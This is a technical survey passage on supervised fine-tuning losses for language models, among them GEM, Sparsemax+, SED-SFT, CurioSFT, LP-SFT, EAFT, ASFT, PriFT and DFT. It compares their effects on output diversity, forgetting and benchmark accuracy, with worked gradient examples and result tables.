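| MATH500 (competition problems) | 78.2% / 46.9% | 77.9% / 49.6% | 79.7% / 45.7% |
| MinervaMath (science problems) | 31.1% / 13.2% | 33.8% / 13.3% | 37.1% / 12.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 79.0% / 54.2% | 73.9% / 56.1% | 82.5% / 48.7% |

TOFU solved the most problems within 16 attempts on all three tests, although its single attempts succeeded less often. Klypa and Cherednichenko read this as evidence of broader exploration. GEM did worse than cross-entropy on GSM8K for all three models, by 3.6 to 6 points, even though its single attempts were more often right.

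However, the cross-entropy models were sampled at temperature 1.0, while the GEM and TOFU models were sampled at 0.3 because their results at 1.0 varied too much from run to run. One wrong token can ruin a long solution. By the temperature equivalence, a converged GEM model with β = 0.7 sampled at 0.3 corresponds to cross-entropy sampled at 0.43. A lower temperature would be expected to improve single attempts and reduce the number of problems solved overall, so the GSM8K result is weak evidence about the loss itself. It also doesn't contradict the gain that Li and colleagues measured on the same test, where both models were sampled at 0.6.

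Models trained with GEM and TOFU needed a sampling temperature below 1.0, because at 1.0 they left enough probability on wrong tokens to make long solutions unreliable. Both losses share a weakness with entropy penalties, which is that they flatten the distribution at routine positions as well as at positions that offer a real choice.

### Sparsemax in training, softmax in sampling

Tempering narrows the distribution used in the loss, but softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the loss never entirely stops pushing up the observed token's probability. In *TS2*, Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026) train with sparsemax, which can give tokens zero probability. Sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every logit and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining values add up to 1. For logits that softmax turns into probabilities of 0.4,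 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, sparsemax gives 0.64, 0.36, 0 and 0.

The matching loss for sparsemax has the same kind of gradient as cross-entropy, with the sparsemax output in place of the softmax probabilities. When token 3 occurs, the logits change by −0.64, −0.36, +1 and 0. Token 4's logit does not fall because the token is outside the support, the set of tokens with a sparsemax output above zero.

Once the observed token's logit is at least 1 above every other, the sparsemax output is one-hot. At that point the loss is

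−u_w + ½ × (u_w² − (u_w − 1)²) + ½ = 0

and so is its gradient. Training has a real stopping point at a finite margin, even with a single observed continuation. If users then sampled from sparsemax, they would always get the same token. Xu and colleagues sample from the softmax of the same logits, where a lone competitor exactly 1 below the observed token still has a probability of 0.27.

The problem is the size of the vocabulary. The loss only requires the observed token's logit to exceed every other token's by 1, however unsuitable the other token is. If all the other tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000 had logits exactly 1 below the observed token's, the softmax would give the observed token a probability of only 0.00002. Real models start from pretrained logits and are nowhere near this worst case, but the effect is still large enough to ruin them. On 100 chat prompts, tokens outside the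 sparsemax support held 55% of the softmax probability on average.

Sparsemax+ therefore adds a penalty on the probability outside the support:

L = sparsemax loss − α × log(Σ_{a in S} q(a))

where S contains the support and the observed token. In the four-token example with α = 0.25, the update becomes −0.63, −0.35, +1.01 and −0.03. The penalty treats the tokens in S as one group and does not care how they share their probability, so it can push down the tail without taking sides among plausible candidates. It cut the average probability outside the support from 55% to 7%.

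The penalty also leaves the loss without a finite optimum. When the observed token's margin reaches 1, the sparsemax part of the loss falls to zero and S shrinks to that token alone. The penalty then becomes α × −log q(w), which never reaches zero at a finite margin. From there on, a Sparsemax+ run with α = 0.25 continues as ordinary cross-entropy at a quarter of the strength.

Xu and colleagues reimplemented Li and colleagues' set-up. Their cross-entropy baseline scored much lower on chat than the original, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

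| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM | Sparsemax+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: chat win rate, best of 32 | 29.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: Self-BLEU | 53.0 | 50.2 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: HumanEval, one attempt | 24.6% | 31.9% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: HumanEval, within 100 | 72.6% | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B: chat win rate, best of 32 | 31.4% | 33.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B: Self-BLEU | 83.2 | 68.8 | 61.0 |
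| Qwen-2-7B: HumanEval, one attempt | 44.9% | 41.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B: HumanEval, within 100 | 86.6% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

GEM and Sparsemax+ both beat cross-entropy when there were many attempts, and Sparsemax+ beat GEM. With only two chat answers to choose from, results for the three losses were within a point of one another on both models. Without the tail penalty, the chat win rate on Llama fell to 12.9%, although diversity scores were very high, because random tokens also make answers differ.

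The margin over GEM depends on α. On Llama, the win rate was 33.1% at α = 0.25, 31.4% at 0.5 (slightly below GEM) and 25.3% at 5. Xu and colleagues ran this sweep on the same chat benchmark they used for the comparison with GEM, and they chose a different α (0.5) for Qwen. Others had already tuned GEM's setting.

When asked 100 times for a single-digit number, the cross-entropy model put almost all its probability on one digit. GEM kept some probability on a few other digits, but its distribution was still close to one-hot. Sparsemax+ spread its probability over more digits while giving little to stray symbols, which is closer to what a user asking for a random digit would want.

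Their evidence that Sparsemax+ retains more pretrained knowledge is weak. Across six tests, most of them multiple-choice, they counted a question as solved if any of 32 answers was right. The Llama model averaged 88.9% with Sparsemax+ and 75.7% with GEM. But a model that guessed uniformly at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in 32 attempts 99.99% of the time, so more varied answers raise this score even when the model knows nothing about the question.

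## Losses that protect only plausible alternatives

GEM and Sparsemax+ apply the same rule at every position, but good alternatives exist at only some of them. If a user asks for the area of a rectangle 5 long and 3 wide, a model could begin with "The area" or "To find". After "5 × 3 =", only 15 is correct, and any probability the model gives to another token can lead to an error. Several methods from 2026 therefore try to preserve variety at positions with more than one good continuation and use cross-entropy at the rest.

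Counts by Wang, Bi and colleagues suggest that fewer than half of the positions in mathematical solutions have plausible alternatives. They had three base models solve 300 competition problems each and counted as plausible any token, other than the chosen one, to which the base model gave a probability of at least 0.05. Qwen3-14B had 39,001 such alternatives across 135,365 positions, so at most 29% of positions offered a choice. The ceilings for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B were 46% and 49%. An entropy penalty flattens the distribution at the other positions too.

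### SED-SFT: a penalty at uncertain positions

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, use the model's own confidence to find the branching points. At each position they add up the probabilities of the k most likely tokens, and a high total means that the next token is nearly settled. They rank positions in a sample of the training data by this total and penalise confidence only where it is lowest. In their best setting, k is 2 and the penalty covers 30% of positions. The loss at each position is

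L = −log q(w) + λ × M × (q(w) − ½)²

where q(w) is the model's probability for the observed token, M is 1 at a penalised position and 0 elsewhere, and λ is 1 in all their experiments.

With k set to 2, the penalty only affects positions where the model spreads its probability over at least three words. If the model splits its probability 60/40 between two good words, the top two add up to 1, so the method treats the position as settled.

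The penalty is smallest when the observed token has a probability of 0.5, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a push towards that point. With λ = 1, however, it is never strong enough to reverse cross-entropy. Differentiating both terms together gives the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

(1 − q(w)) × (1 + 2q(w))

This factor is 1.08 at a probability of 0.1, 1 at 0.5, 0.28 at 0.9 and 0.03 at 0.99. It stays positive below 1, so the loss is still lowest when the observed token has a probability of 1, and the penalty only slows the approach. Over t steps on a single example, the probability left for the other tokens shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, compared with 1/t under cross-entropy. With a λ of 2, the observed token's probability would have stopped rising at 0.81. As in focal loss, the factor applies equally to every logit, so it does not single out the good alternatives.

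Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples and then applied GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. For GRPO, they used 2,069 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks before and after GRPO, and the Self-BLEU of the Llama model's answers.

| Fine-tuning loss | Self-BLEU | Llama-3.2-3B: before / after | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: before / after |
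|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1 | 22.3 / 35.7 | 43.3 / 56.0 |
| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6 / 32.7 | 40.9 / 55.5 |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4 / 31.0 | 54.2 / 55.4 |
| SED-SFT, penalty everywhere | – | 21.5 / 35.1 | 42.2 / 56.6 |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0 / 37.7 | 42.3 / 57.2 |

SED-SFT started slightly behind cross-entropy and finished 2.1 points ahead on Llama and 1.2 on Qwen. Applying the penalty at every position, instead of only at selected ones, left Llama below its cross-entropy result and halved the gain on Qwen.

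The gain depends heavily on the settings. When the penalty covered 20% or 50% of the positions, the Llama average was 35.7, the same as for cross-entropy. With k = 1 it was 34.7, and with k = 3 it was 36.9. Chen and colleagues compared these settings on the same eight benchmarks used for the main result, which favours the winning setting. The Self-BLEU scores come from answers to AIME, a hard high-school contest on which the fine-tuned Llama models solved about 1% of problems, so almost all of the extra variety is among wrong answers.

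### CurioSFT: more entropy where it is already high

Wang, Gu and colleagues found that a plain entropy term did not help mathematics, but that restricting it to the most uncertain fifth of tokens improved results on other subjects. Their method, CurioSFT, replaces the hard cut-off with a gradual one. It keeps a second copy of the model, the teacher, and regularly updates it from the model in training. At each position it measures the teacher's entropy H and sets a target increase:

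increase = 0.5 × sigmoid(2 × (H − 1.2))

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the entropy increase grows with H, from 0.05 nats when H is 0.1 to 0.25 when H is 1.2 and 0.42 when H is 2. A search then finds the temperature that raises the teacher's entropy by this amount, within limits of 1.1 and 1.5. Because the lower limit is above 1, the temperature slightly flattens even low-entropy distributions.

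Training adds a second term to cross-entropy, which pulls the model towards the flattened teacher:

L = −log q(w) + ½ × (log q(w) − log r(w))²

where r is the teacher's distribution at the chosen temperature. Raising the temperature keeps the tokens in their original order, and Wang, Gu and colleagues present this as the method's main advantage over an entropy term. But the published formula sums over positions and not over the vocabulary, so it appears to compare only the two probabilities of the observed token. On that reading, the whole loss has the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

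1 − log(q(w) / r(w))

Suppose the model and the teacher both give four tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A distribution over four tokens cannot reach the target entropy, so the temperature search stops at its maximum of 1.5, where the teacher gives 0.35, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.14. The update is 13% smaller than under cross-entropy when the token in the data is the most likely one, and 33% larger when it is the least likely. DFT does the opposite, since it gives the most weight to tokens that the model already expects.

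In the main experiment, Wang, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems and then ran 500 steps of GRPO. One of their baselines, Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning (PSFT), limits how far each update can move the model. In each pair of scores, the first is for mathematics and the second is for three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Fine-tuning loss | Token entropy | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
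|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5 / 51.3 | 53.7 / 59.3 |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4 / 53.0 | 54.4 / 59.8 |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3 / 51.5 | 56.8 / 61.1 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 / 53.7 | 56.2 / 59.4 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 / 54.2 | 58.7 / 61.7 |

CurioSFT beat cross-entropy by 2.5 points on mathematics before reinforcement learning and by 5.0 after it. Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute the larger lead to the entropy that CurioSFT preserves. The results for the other methods fit that explanation less well. PSFT had almost the same entropy as cross-entropy but gained more from reinforcement learning (6.5 points against 5.2). GEM had by far the highest entropy but gained less than CurioSFT (6.9 against 7.7).

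An ablation gives better evidence that choosing positions helps. When the teacher used a fixed temperature of 1.3 everywhere, entropy was slightly higher, at 0.45, but accuracy fell to 49.8 on mathematics and 52.2 on the other tests. With a similar amount of entropy, accuracy was therefore higher when the method concentrated the entropy at uncertain positions. Gains on other models were smaller. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CurioSFT added 0.5 points before reinforcement learning and 2.0 after, and on Qwen3-4B it added 1.6 and 2.3. Each training step took about 25% longer.

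### LP-SFT: keeping alternatives in proportion

CurioSFT's teacher follows the model being trained, so an alternative that disappears from the model soon disappears from the teacher too. LP-SFT (Local-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning) instead uses the base model as a fixed reference.

Wang, Bi and colleagues based the design on the groups of nearly equally likely candidates they had found in next-token distributions. At each position they kept the 30 most likely tokens and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1. They computed the effective number of choices in two ways, as the exponential of the entropy (N₁) and as the inverse of the collision probability (N₂). The ratio N₂/N₁ is 1 only if all the remaining candidates are equally likely. For probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 3.33/3.60, or 0.93.

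Positions with a ratio close to 1 clustered where N₁ was 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10. Their entropies therefore cluster near ln k, where k is the number of equally good candidates. In one solution to an equation, the model gave *divide*, *let* and *we* a probability of one third each after "Now,". The cluster at 10 mostly comes from undetermined digits. Instruction-tuned models generally had more positions with one to five equally good candidates than base models did, but above five the difference shrank or reversed.

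Rounding may explain part of this regularity. In one published example, three candidates for a digit have a probability of 0.167, three have 0.131 and one has 0.102, so each level is about *e*^−0.25 times the one above. Other examples have steps of about *e*^−0.125. Rounding the logits to multiples of 0.125 would produce these steps, and a common 16-bit number format has that spacing for values between 16 and 32. Rounding turns near-ties into exact ties, so the candidates' probabilities are probably close but less equal than they appear.

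The loss takes the base model's ten most likely tokens at each position and removes the observed token if it is among them. Let A be the remaining set, q₀ the base model's distribution and q the distribution of the model in training. Within A, the method rescales both distributions to sum to 1:

q̂₀(a) = q₀(a) / Σ_{b in A} q₀(b)

q̂(a) = q(a) / Σ_{b in A} q(b)

It then adds the KL divergence between them to cross-entropy, with a weight μ of 1 by default:

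L = −log q(w) + μ × Σ_{a in A} q̂₀(a) × log(q̂₀(a) / q̂(a))

The gradient on each logit depends on the kind of token:

- observed token: q(w) − 1
- token in A: q(a) + μ × (q̂(a) − q̂₀(a))
- any other token: q(a)

The observed token gets exactly the push that cross-entropy gives it. The added term only moves logit among the alternatives, back towards the proportions they had in the base model. In the four-token example with token 3 observed, the alternatives start in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1. Ten steps of size 1 have these effects:

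| Loss | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (observed) | Token 4 | Token 1 ÷ token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| LP-SFT | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 3.2 |

Like cross-entropy, LP-SFT gives the observed token a probability of 1 at its optimum, so its peak is just as sharp. Wang, Bi and colleagues intended this because they wanted the demonstration to have its full effect. They show that, if the base model gives equal probability to three tokens, including the observed one, keeping the observed token in the protected set would cap its probability at 0.67. Removing it but skipping the rescaling would cap it at 0.60.

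The method therefore adds little variety at a fully sharpened position when a user samples at a temperature of 1. It does keep the better alternatives ranked above the worse ones, so a higher temperature can bring them back in sensible proportions. It protects only the ten tokens, so the gap between *tea* and the thousands of tokens outside the set can still narrow. In a test on Qwen3-4B, extending the set to the whole vocabulary raised the average score only from 58.8 to 59.0 and required keeping the base model in memory throughout training.

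Wang, Bi and colleagues measured how many of the plausible alternatives in the 300 solved problems survived fine-tuning. They counted an alternative as collapsed if its probability fell below 0.001, which is at least a fiftyfold drop. Three epochs of cross-entropy training on UltraFeedback collapsed between 3.7% and 13.3% of the alternatives, depending on the model. DFT collapsed about 70%, and LP-SFT between 0.8% and 1.8%.

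Their broadest comparison fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of chat, code and mathematics data. The average of nine scores was 66.8 for the base model, 58.6 after cross-entropy, 57.4 after GEM and 65.3 after LP-SFT. All three losses lowered the average, LP-SFT by the least. On Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned on 30,000 chat examples, LP-SFT scored 63.8, slightly above the base model's 63.5, while cross-entropy scored 54.0.

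Llama-3.1-8B was an exception in mathematics. The table shows its success rate on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with one attempt and with 16.

| Training data | Base model | Cross-entropy | LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.6% / 44.2% | 31.7% / 70.0% | 25.4% / 66.2% |
| Chat | 8.6% / 44.2% | 10.8% / 45.8% | 9.4% / 42.0% |
| Code | 8.6% / 44.2% | 7.3% / 33.4% | 8.3% / 38.6% |

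Wang, Bi and colleagues suggest that stronger base models have more reliable preferences to preserve. The results fit that explanation. Llama had a lot to learn from the mathematics data, and preserving its old preferences interfered with that. Preserving them limited the damage from training on the code data, from which Llama learned no mathematics.

### EAFT, ASFT and the base model as an anchor

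Other recent losses protect what the model already knows rather than its alternatives. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, blame forgetting on "confident conflicts", where the model is sure of one token and the data contain another. For example, a model might be sure the next word is "ball" when the text has "truncated icosahedron". When they left tokens in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability out of the loss, most of the forgetting disappeared.

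Diao and colleagues' loss, EAFT, multiplies the cross-entropy at each position by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by ln 20 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The weight is 0.06 when four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.43 when they have 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The model therefore learns mostly at positions where several tokens are plausible, which is where cross-entropy does the most harm to good alternatives. After mathematics training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three general tests fell from 81.1 to 76.5 with cross-entropy but only to 80.1 with EAFT. Both models scored about the same on mathematics. This is good evidence that EAFT reduces forgetting, but Diao and colleagues did not test whether it preserves variety.

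Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) is a repair of DFT. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, designed DFT to cancel the inverse-probability reward that cross-entropy implies, so that every demonstrated token earns a reward of 1. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out a side effect. As training raises the tokens that the model already favours, their weights rise as well, and the model drifts towards a shrinking part of the data. ASFT adds a penalty for distance from the base model:

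L = DFT loss + λ × KL(q₀‖q), with λ = 0.05

This penalty covers the whole distribution, which gives the loss a finite optimum even for a single demonstration. Setting the gradient to zero gives each alternative a probability of

q(a) = λ × q₀(a) / (q(w) + λ)

In the four-token example, the model's probabilities settle at 0.020, 0.015, 0.960 and 0.005. The observed token's probability stays below 1, and the alternatives keep their original 4:3:1 ratio, though they share only 4% of the probability.

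The table gives average accuracy for models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, Llama-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 33.4 | 16.7 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 28.8 |

DFT did much better than cross-entropy on mathematics but left the medical model worse than before training. A likely reason is that medical training has to teach facts to which the model assigns low probability, and DFT learns least from those tokens. With 100,000 medical examples, however, DFT overtook cross-entropy, 38.1 to 35.7.

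The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using ASFT at a much larger scale, to fine-tune GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, on a curated set of tool-use examples with λ = 0.1. This version estimates the KL penalty only from the observed tokens, so it limits how far each observed token's probability can move but does not directly preserve the relative probabilities of the alternatives.

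Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, traced DFT's drift to the source of its weights. They grouped held-out tokens by their probability before training. Under DFT, the probabilities of the groups that started highest quickly rose towards 1, while those of the lowest group fell towards 0. PriFT keeps the DFT formula but takes the weight from the frozen base model instead of the model being trained. If the base model and the data both split 60/40 between two options, the weighted loss settles at 69/31 and DFT at 100/0. A variant of PriFT trains only on tokens that rank high enough in the base model's distribution.

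They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 mathematics problems and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Method | One attempt | Within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| EAFT | 23.1% | 56.8% |
| ASFT | 35.9% | 60.9% |
| PriFT, base-model weights | 39.7% | 68.6% |

DFT raised single-attempt accuracy by half compared with cross-entropy, but solved fewer problems within 16 attempts than either cross-entropy or the base model. Its success rate levelled off early as the number of attempts grew, and a large share of its tokens had near-zero entropy. Changing only the source of the weights added 14.8 points to the 16-attempt score.

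### Why GEM and DFT change places

The number of attempts explains some of the disagreement between these tests. Wang, Bi and colleagues averaged nine scores for Qwen3-14B: four for single attempts, four for 10 to 32 attempts, and one for a test of general knowledge. Separating the single-attempt scores from the multiple-attempt scores changes the ranking.

| Loss | All nine scores | One attempt | Several attempts |
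|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.8 | 56.0 | 74.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 58.6 | 42.9 | 69.4 |
| GEM | 57.4 | 40.5 | 69.2 |
| DFT | 52.3 | 44.4 | 53.8 |
| EAFT | 60.5 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| ASFT | 60.3 | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| LP-SFT | 65.3 | 53.7 | 73.2 |

DFT and ASFT beat cross-entropy on single attempts and lost to it on repeated ones. GEM should do the reverse, but on this mixture of data it had no advantage over cross-entropy on repeated attempts. After training on chat data alone, it did show the expected pattern, solving 43.0% of MATH-500 in one attempt and 83.6% within 16, compared with 45.2% and 81.0% for cross-entropy.

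The sampling temperature also matters. Suppose a solution has 100 routine tokens, and at each one the model gives the right token 0.99 and a single wrong token 0.01. At a temperature of 1, only 37% of samples contain no error. At 0.6, the wrong token's share falls to 0.05%, and 95% of samples are free of errors. DFT removes these small errors during training, so it has a large advantage at a temperature of 1 and less to offer at 0.6. The following single-attempt scores, all from mathematics tests before any reinforcement learning, fit this account:

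| Test | Temperature | Cross-entropy | GEM | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Su and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, 100,000 examples | 1.0 | 19.2 | – | 26.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.0 or 0.7 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 54.2 |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.6 | 48.5 | 49.3 | 48.4 |
| Wang, Bi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, mathematics data | 0.6 | 64.5 | 61.5 | 48.3 |

GEM behaves roughly as the opposite case, since it leaves more probability on unlikely tokens and benefits from a lower temperature.

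Temperature cannot explain all of these results. Wang, Bi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on chat data and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. With DFT, the model solved 52.9% of MATH-500 in one attempt, compared with 47.9% for the base model and 41.8% for cross-entropy. One possible reason is that a model can learn little mathematics from chat data, and DFT learns little from the tokens that would overwrite what the model knows. The number of epochs may also matter, because DFT's drift reinforces itself. Wang, Bi and colleagues trained for three epochs, while Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained for one and found DFT well ahead of cross-entropy on mathematics problems from the same source.

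Reinforcement learning changes the ranking again. In Chen and colleagues' test on Qwen, DFT led cross-entropy by 10.9 points before reinforcement learning, but then gained only 1.1 points, while cross-entropy gained 12.7. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues found the same pattern, with gains of 3 to 4 points after DFT and 14 to 20 after cross-entropy. Wang, Gu and colleagues, however, found that DFT gained slightly more than cross-entropy at a temperature of 0.6. At higher temperatures, part of the gain from reinforcement learning probably comes from sharpening the output distribution, which DFT has already done.

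After reinforcement learning, GEM scored 2.5 points above cross-entropy in Wang, Gu and colleagues' experiment but 3.0 points below it on Chen and colleagues' Llama model. Differences in the models and the number of problems may have contributed. Wang, Gu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a specialised mathematics model with 46,000 problems, while Chen and colleagues used a small general model and about 2,000 problems. In a weaker model, more of the probability that GEM preserves is on wrong tokens, and reinforcement learning with fewer problems has less opportunity to remove it.

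Chen and colleagues; Wang, Gu and colleagues; and Wang, Bi and colleagues each used the same sampling temperature for all the losses on each benchmark. A loss that produces sharper distributions works best at a higher temperature than one that produces flatter distributions, so these rankings partly depend on how well the shared temperature suits each loss.
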